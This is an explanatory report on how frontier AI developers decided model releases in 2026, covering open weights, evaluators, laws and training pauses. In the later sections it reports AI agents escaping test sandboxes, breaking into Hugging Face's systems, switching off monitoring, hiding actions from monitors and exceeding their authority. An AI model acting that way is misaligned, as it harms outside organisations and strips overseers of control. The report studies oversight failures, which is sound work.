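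On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that it had trained to imitate Muse, under a licence that allows almost any use. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave the smaller model 35 points for general ability, compared with 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing only the weaker model is a simple way to get some of the benefits, particularly privacy and low cost, while withholding the most dangerous abilities.

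Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they are frontier models. Meta therefore could not escape those duties by publishing a frontier model's weights.

On 15 October, Meta published Muse Spark Open (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). The model is based on version 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as reasons for generally keeping the most advanced models closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands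 its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*), and doing so also protects sales.

Meta therefore had at least nine weeks of experience with version 1.2 as a closed model before it published a variant, much as the waiting formula recommends. The delay was useful for safety only if Meta looked for misuse during that time and would have kept the model closed after finding enough of it.

The extra safety training is a weak substitute for Meta's hosted safeguards because users can remove it. PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, an automated summary, says that Meta's assessment of Muse Spark found elevated chemical and biological risks and that Meta added safeguards before release. If the same was true of version 1.2, the case for Muse Spark Open would need evidence that the risk stays acceptable without the hosted safeguards. The availability of Kimi K3 helps Meta's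 case a little, since it beat Muse Spark Open on one programming test, 85 to 76.4, though Meta's model did better on a tool-use test.

### Chinese and European developers

Z.ai and the French company Mistral are among the Seoul signatories that had not published a framework, according to METR's index. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi did not sign the commitments, and none of their frameworks appeared among the twelve in METR's December 2025 comparison. A developer without a published framework may still test its models carefully, but outsiders can't check whether a release meets conditions the developer set beforehand.

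Z.ai has come closest to a public release decision of this kind. On 14 August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but reported that the model's cyber abilities grew faster than expected. During the delay it tested the model, strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication, according to Axios.

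With the invented figures used earlier, a two-week delay would lose only about 1 point, so at a 5% probability of danger it would be worthwhile if the tests had even a 2% chance of catching a dangerous model. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance and didn't state what result would make it keep the weights private. The model card released with the weights includes many ability scores but no results from the safety tests. Readers can't tell whether the delay was a real test or only a short head start for the partners. Two weeks was a modest head start, since maintainers in Anthropic's project had needed about that long on average to patch a single serious flaw.

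Competitors criticised the release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with cyber skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a closed alternative. When Z.ai announced the model, it had argued that an open world also needs open defences. In support, it claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, and offered to scan open-source projects.

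Much of the independent evidence about these models comes from governments. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not prevent it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and rated its safeguards and security as mixed overall. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. The most serious outcome in that test is running code of the model's choice on a target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20. This was reassuring about Kimi K3, but it was reassuring about open models in general for only a few weeks, until Z.ai's own tests put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

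### How far open models trail

The US government considered restricting open weights two years earlier. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, examined the question for President Biden in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and recommended that the government watch for new risks but not restrict the models then available. It argued that open weights let small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals build on earlier work. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA also admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models, and that measuring marginal risk would be extremely difficult even if one could predict their abilities.

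This was a reasonable response to weak evidence about 2024 models. But once monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, a restriction can stop only its successors, so monitoring protects people only if the government can act before the next dangerous release. By summer 2026, the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews did not yet cover these models.

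Researchers can now estimate how long closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research organisation's own estimates, and AISI has published estimates for cybersecurity.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
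| AISI, 2026 | Cyber ability, with GLM-5.2 as the best open model | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside hosts that serve a degraded version of the open models.

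Open models lag closed ones by about half a year, which limits what one company achieves by keeping its weights private but still gives defenders useful time. By Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of early 2026, so it was probably still behind Claude Mythos Preview. If so, the defenders who got Mythos Preview in April were ahead of users of open models for at least six months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that a shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare, and noted that open models are much cheaper to run and have safeguards that are easy to bypass.

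A model can also do damage without being the best. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Mozilla's programmers work in public, so anyone can read a fix early and work out what flaw it corrects. GLM-5.3 produced attacks for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. This is stronger evidence of real risk than a test score, because the target was widely used software. Since nobody can now withdraw the model, Mozilla has a strong reason to deliver fixes sooner after writing them.

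### Safeguards that survive a download

Developers could publish more models safely if they could build in safeguards that users can't easily remove. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to supply the material and train the model on it. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the model, and further training can bring it out again.

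In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats from models' training data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted further training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than earlier studies of such safeguards had tried. In all but one case, they were harder to attack than models with other safeguards. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, although it weakened some of the other safeguards. Combining filtering with other safeguards gave the strongest protection.

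OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halved several other sets of biological data. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model can still learn a lot from half of a dataset. Wallace and colleagues saw a possible advantage in their result, since an attacker might gain little by adding back data whose removal had made little difference.

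Filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Attackers in the tests of filtered models used up to 300 million tokens, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions, so a well-funded group could use far more than the tests did if it could find suitable material. A model that can search the web may also find information that was filtered out of its training data. Web browsing accounted for much of the improvement in OpenAI's retrained biology model, so testers should give a filtered model a search tool before they conclude that it is safe.

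Filtering training data works better for biology than for cybersecurity. A developer can remove specialised work on dangerous viruses and still have a model that helps with most biology, but the knowledge needed to break software is largely the same as the knowledge needed to write and repair it. GLM-5.3 gained its cyber skills in later training, so filtering the original data would not have prevented this.

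*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats managing these models' risks as an unsolved problem. It draws in part on studies of how safety training can fail when users retrain a model or merge it with another. For cybersecurity in particular, no published safeguard is reliable enough for developers to release a dangerous model's weights safely. They have to either show that the model isn't dangerous enough to need such a safeguard or offer the model only as a hosted service.

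## Who signs the decision, and who can check it

The largest American developers profit from releasing their models, and one of their own senior managers usually approves how widely each model is released. Directors, outside testers, employees and governments can examine the decision to some extent, but few of them can stop it.

### From draft to signature

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group only makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release the model and accept the residual risk. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that OpenAI had brought all its safety governance under the group by April 2025 and rotated the group's leadership every year. OpenAI said the rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives, but it also gives a leader little time to build the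 standing needed to oppose a launch.

The Safety and Security Committee oversees management and is made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, helped give this arrangement legal force when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. He signed a binding agreement that requires a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. No other large developer has disclosed that a body outside its management has such clear power to stop a release. The value of this power depends on how much the directors know, and they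 get most of their information from the managers they oversee.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. They normally tell the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but both bodies must approve the report when marginal risk plays a major role. For models released between Risk Reports, the officer approves each relevant release decision.

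Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. These roles can conflict. The officer is also an employee, and the policy has no procedure for handling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. It also helps choose the directors, who can replace the chief executive. That power could correct a pattern of bad decisions but would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

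Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed less. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's response to an early warning about a model's abilities goes to internal governance bodies. Meta's 2025 framework leaves decisions to senior staff. Its board would find it hard to overrule Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the shareholder votes. In 2025 xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. None of these frameworks described a body outside management that could veto a release.

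### Testing before release

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. OpenAI says the GPT-5 tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with those two government institutes. Anthropic lists the same two institutes and METR among its outside testers.

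The institutes can't block a release. The developer decides which version to share and what to do about the results. Outside testers often get too little access, information and time to test rigorously, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). A tester who gets a model a week before launch, with its safeguards on, can find a serious fault but can't give much assurance that none exists.

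More time with the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the worst harm could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo wanted to be an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports its first point, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing.

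### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

Outside reviewers can check a developer's reasoning as well as its model. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report omits information a researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its officer, chief executive, Board or Trust decides whether the omissions are serious enough to require the review.

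The rules for a full review are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

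Anthropic has also sought reviews that its policy didn't require. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, and the sections on misaligned models and automated research in the August report. By October, SecureBio was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. thezvi noted that the Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, and thought it should next time.

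METR's work on Anthropic's February report shows how such a review can influence a company. METR published an original review, then an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report. Both versions include an appendix on the differences between them (METR, 2026). But much of the evidence remained private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research, and a staff survey. The reviewers had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it from the public.

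These reviews also arrive too late to affect most releases, though they can still improve the next decision. METR published its first review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners. Its two reviews of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November.

Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether Anthropic's decisions were good.

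### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would bring in such evaluators and give them "employee-like access". They could follow a model from training to release instead of receiving it at the end.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly criticise the redactions without revealing what they conceal. UA.News' *Anthropic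 grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, says that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, signed a month later, have a narrower scope.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to that of risk assessment staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
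| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Employees need approval before they can discuss matters of substance |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, with test and monitoring records | Covers one run, which is less than METR proposed |
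| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Researchers working inside the company | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI did not deliver the access Altman had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the four assessors, states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on any request for more access.

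Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This defeats much of the purpose of being inside the company, because the most useful person to talk to may be someone who disagrees with the official account.

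OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. A new programme needs to protect trade secrets and security, but Anthropic had similar secrets and still gave METR much broader access.

thezvi welcomed all four agreements but observed that none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator could therefore find that a test was badly designed without learning whether managers had ignored its result before a launch. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions. That would come much closer to checking the decision itself.

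Under its arrangement with OpenAI, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, including anything that OpenAI removes from the public version. This is useful because it gives independent evidence to people who can halt a release. Transluce can also take complaints about access directly to the committee. It accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report publicly which requests for access the company refused.

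Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what its assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is fair. It also applies to Anthropic, because both companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Anthropic gives most evaluators less freedom than it gives METR. It has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, in the lowest, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings.

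Even generous access is of limited use without enough time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Employees who raise concerns

Employees can often see a problem before outsiders do. Anthropic lets them report breaches of its policy anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The Board hears about all reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

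At least 200 employees also receive the complete Risk Report, and staff with ordinary clearance receive a minimally redacted version. These employees can check whether the public version leaves out anything important. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

How a company treats employees who speak to outsiders probably affects this kind of reporting more than the written procedure does. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies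 on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said the company told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying which communication it meant. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) describes a letter in which the three fired researchers told the Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid.

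Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not publicly described the breaches. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, since they don't know which conversation got a colleague fired. The approved lists introduced in November could reduce this uncertainty by making clear who may talk, but they probably also reduce how much evaluators hear.

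California's frontier AI act, SB 53, forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority over the matter. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients.

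### What the law requires

Parts of the frontier safety frameworks are now legal duties. A law can require a developer to publish a framework, to follow the one it has published, or to keep risk below a standard set by someone else. A developer could meet the first two requirements with a very weak framework.

| Law | Publish a framework? | Follow it? | Meet an outside standard of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
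| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | Signatories of the Code send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Yes | Partly, because developers set their own criteria but regulators can judge the result |

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

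The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead follows California's approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. "Unreasonable risk" is hard to define, but the earlier wording would have let a court disagree with the developer about whether a model was safe enough to release.

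The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act. Signing the voluntary Code is one way to show that they do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model in the EU. The Code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate", as Charnock and colleagues pointed out.

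OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept their voluntary frameworks separate from their legal ones. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic says that it addresses legal definitions in separate compliance documents. California requires OpenAI to follow the document it has designated as its legal framework, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not be binding under SB 53.

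The legal framework adds some checks inside OpenAI. The company must assess the framework at least once a year, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of an update.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's arrangements plausibly met the accord but fell well short of Altman's earlier pledge, which suggests that the accord does not require companies to give assessors much access.

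### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleged that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of.

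The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its work and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on general laws not written for AI.

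According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cited OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count violations in other ways. The other remedies could cost OpenAI much more. Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would also force it to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

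OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. Other companies' incidents support his point that the problem is common, but they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

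No court has yet ruled on either claim. If Bonta wins the claim about misleading statements, a developer's voluntary promises could become enforceable even when its legal framework leaves them out. The promises would then be more reliable, but companies might make fewer of them.

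## Reopening the decision: pauses, withdrawals and rewritten rules

A developer decides how widely to release a model using estimates of what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and what attackers can get elsewhere. Any of these estimates can turn out to be wrong, and several kinds of event should send the developer back to the decision:

- Somebody finds a new capability, because testers get more out of the model than before or because further training has improved it.
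- A safeguard fails, or turns out never to have been on, as with Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors.
- The model causes an incident, or helps a user to cause one.
- A rival releases a comparable model, which changes how much risk this one adds, or shows that better safeguards are practical.

A single failure can be enough to overturn the original judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 90% sure its safeguards are strong, meaning that they fail in 1% of months. It gives a 10% chance that they are weak and fail in 20% of months. If they fail in the first month, the chance that they are weak rises to

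(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 69%.

A first month without a failure lowers that chance only from 10% to about 8%. The developer therefore has good reason to stop as soon as something goes wrong and investigate afterwards, if it still controls the model.

### The stoppages of 2026

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Did the developer's framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
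| Claude Fable 5, June | Researchers reportedly got past its cyber safeguards | Access for foreign users | Temporary; Anthropic was selling version 5.1 by September | No; the US government ordered it |
| OpenAI's training pause, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | No specific rule |
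| Astra security requirements, 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new controls | Until each piece of work complied | Yes for a Critical model, which Astra was not yet confirmed to be |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Only in general terms |
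| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests found it more deceptive and more likely to exceed its authority | The planned public release | Still held back on 18 November | Probably, because of its likely cyber ability |
| Anthropic's August pause | A run of cyber incidents across the industry | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks | No specific rule |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Precaution | The start of training | At least six weeks | No |

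Fable 5 was the only one of these models that was already on general sale and that someone outside the company stopped. Anthropic could comply because it hosts the model. Neither Anthropic, in its policy, nor the government had published a cyber threshold that applied to Fable, so nobody could say in advance what Anthropic would have to show to get access restored.

### Danger before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No customer was involved, and a decision about public release could not have prevented the breach.

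OpenAI had monitored its models mainly in the settings it considered riskiest, which were staff using frontier models for their work and its frontier reinforcement learning runs. In August, it acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools. It later tested the safeguards that customers' versions had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had suitable protection but was not using it where the danger arose. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, already knowing what the attack looked like.

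The gap exists partly because developers test for dangerous abilities by giving a model tools and removing its refusals. In a framework built around release, this test is how developers discover the danger, but the test can itself be dangerous if the model is good at breaking into computers.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had a single sentence on alignment, and called the 2025 version much better because it covered misaligned models used inside the company. However, the 2025 rule for High cyber ability applied before large-scale internal use, and a company could run many tests without counting them as large-scale use. According to GovAI, Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires its Risk Reports to cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its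 public models.

### OpenAI stops, restarts and stops again

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while researchers used smaller runs to look for evidence that the model would behave well and that the safeguards worked.

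OpenAI restricted work on Astra for a separate reason. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model, and it paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet have isolated test environments, restricted network access and other new controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. A significant number of workloads were still paused eleven days later. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which was sensible because ending the pause depended on that research.

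Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The rule applies to models at the Critical level, but OpenAI followed it about three weeks before deciding that Astra had reached that level. This is good evidence that a written threshold can affect what a company does. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April for the same reason, but that limited the model's release, whereas OpenAI interrupted Astra's development.

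By 1 September OpenAI had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments. It also had better evidence about Astra, from a test it had built using the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, with tempting targets added in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result suggests a real improvement, but OpenAI had paid particular attention to this kind of restraint when training Astra, so it is weaker evidence about misbehaviour nobody had anticipated.

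Containment failed again on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In August, OpenAI had described new network controls designed to stop a compromised workload or service from opening a route to the internet on its own. The September failure suggests that the controls did not yet cover everything or did not work as intended.

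OpenAI made this second pause public on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed some incidents from the summer. In one, its agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. The timing made those incidents look like the cause of the pause. OpenAI later blamed the research model's escape instead and said the pause lasted 11 days, which implies that it began on 20 September. The public therefore learned of the pause only about halfway through, and at first without a clear explanation.

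OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which set no test that outsiders could check. Its testing before it restarted on 1 October was more persuasive. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

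The agents' success also shows how much the August repairs had left unfixed. Before restarting, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet, which it described in November as the responsible approach to training frontier models. It also built a control that it says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

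OpenAI's framework supported the September pause only in general terms. It requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so a flaw in them was a reason to stop. But it doesn't specify how long a pause should last after an escape or what evidence should permit a restart.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, is a clearer case of tests changing a release. The framework has no separate threshold for misalignment, but OpenAI reads the Critical rule for cybersecurity as requiring protection against a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself. A successor to Astra that exceeded its authority more often would have had trouble meeting that requirement. OpenAI gave a less specific reason, that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has since offered customers GPT-6.2 Astra, so it seems to have lost one version and some time without losing its place in the market.

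### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic at first said its safety guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, which makes its earlier assurance look too confident.

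In a share prospectus dated 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its threshold for automated research, which its policy treats as the most serious. Eight days later it amended the prospectus to announce that it had met the threshold, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reported.

The determination concerned the company's progress rather than a particular model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic as basing it on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one. Still,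 the system card alone gave readers little indication of the coming announcement.

METR had earlier seen both private and public versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Later in November, shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in building its next generation of models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage, from November to January because it first wanted better protection for the weights and higher standards of alignment. It also moved dozens of employees from building models to security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei called the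 delay a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had caused it. Anthropic may extend the delay if the work is not far enough along by January.

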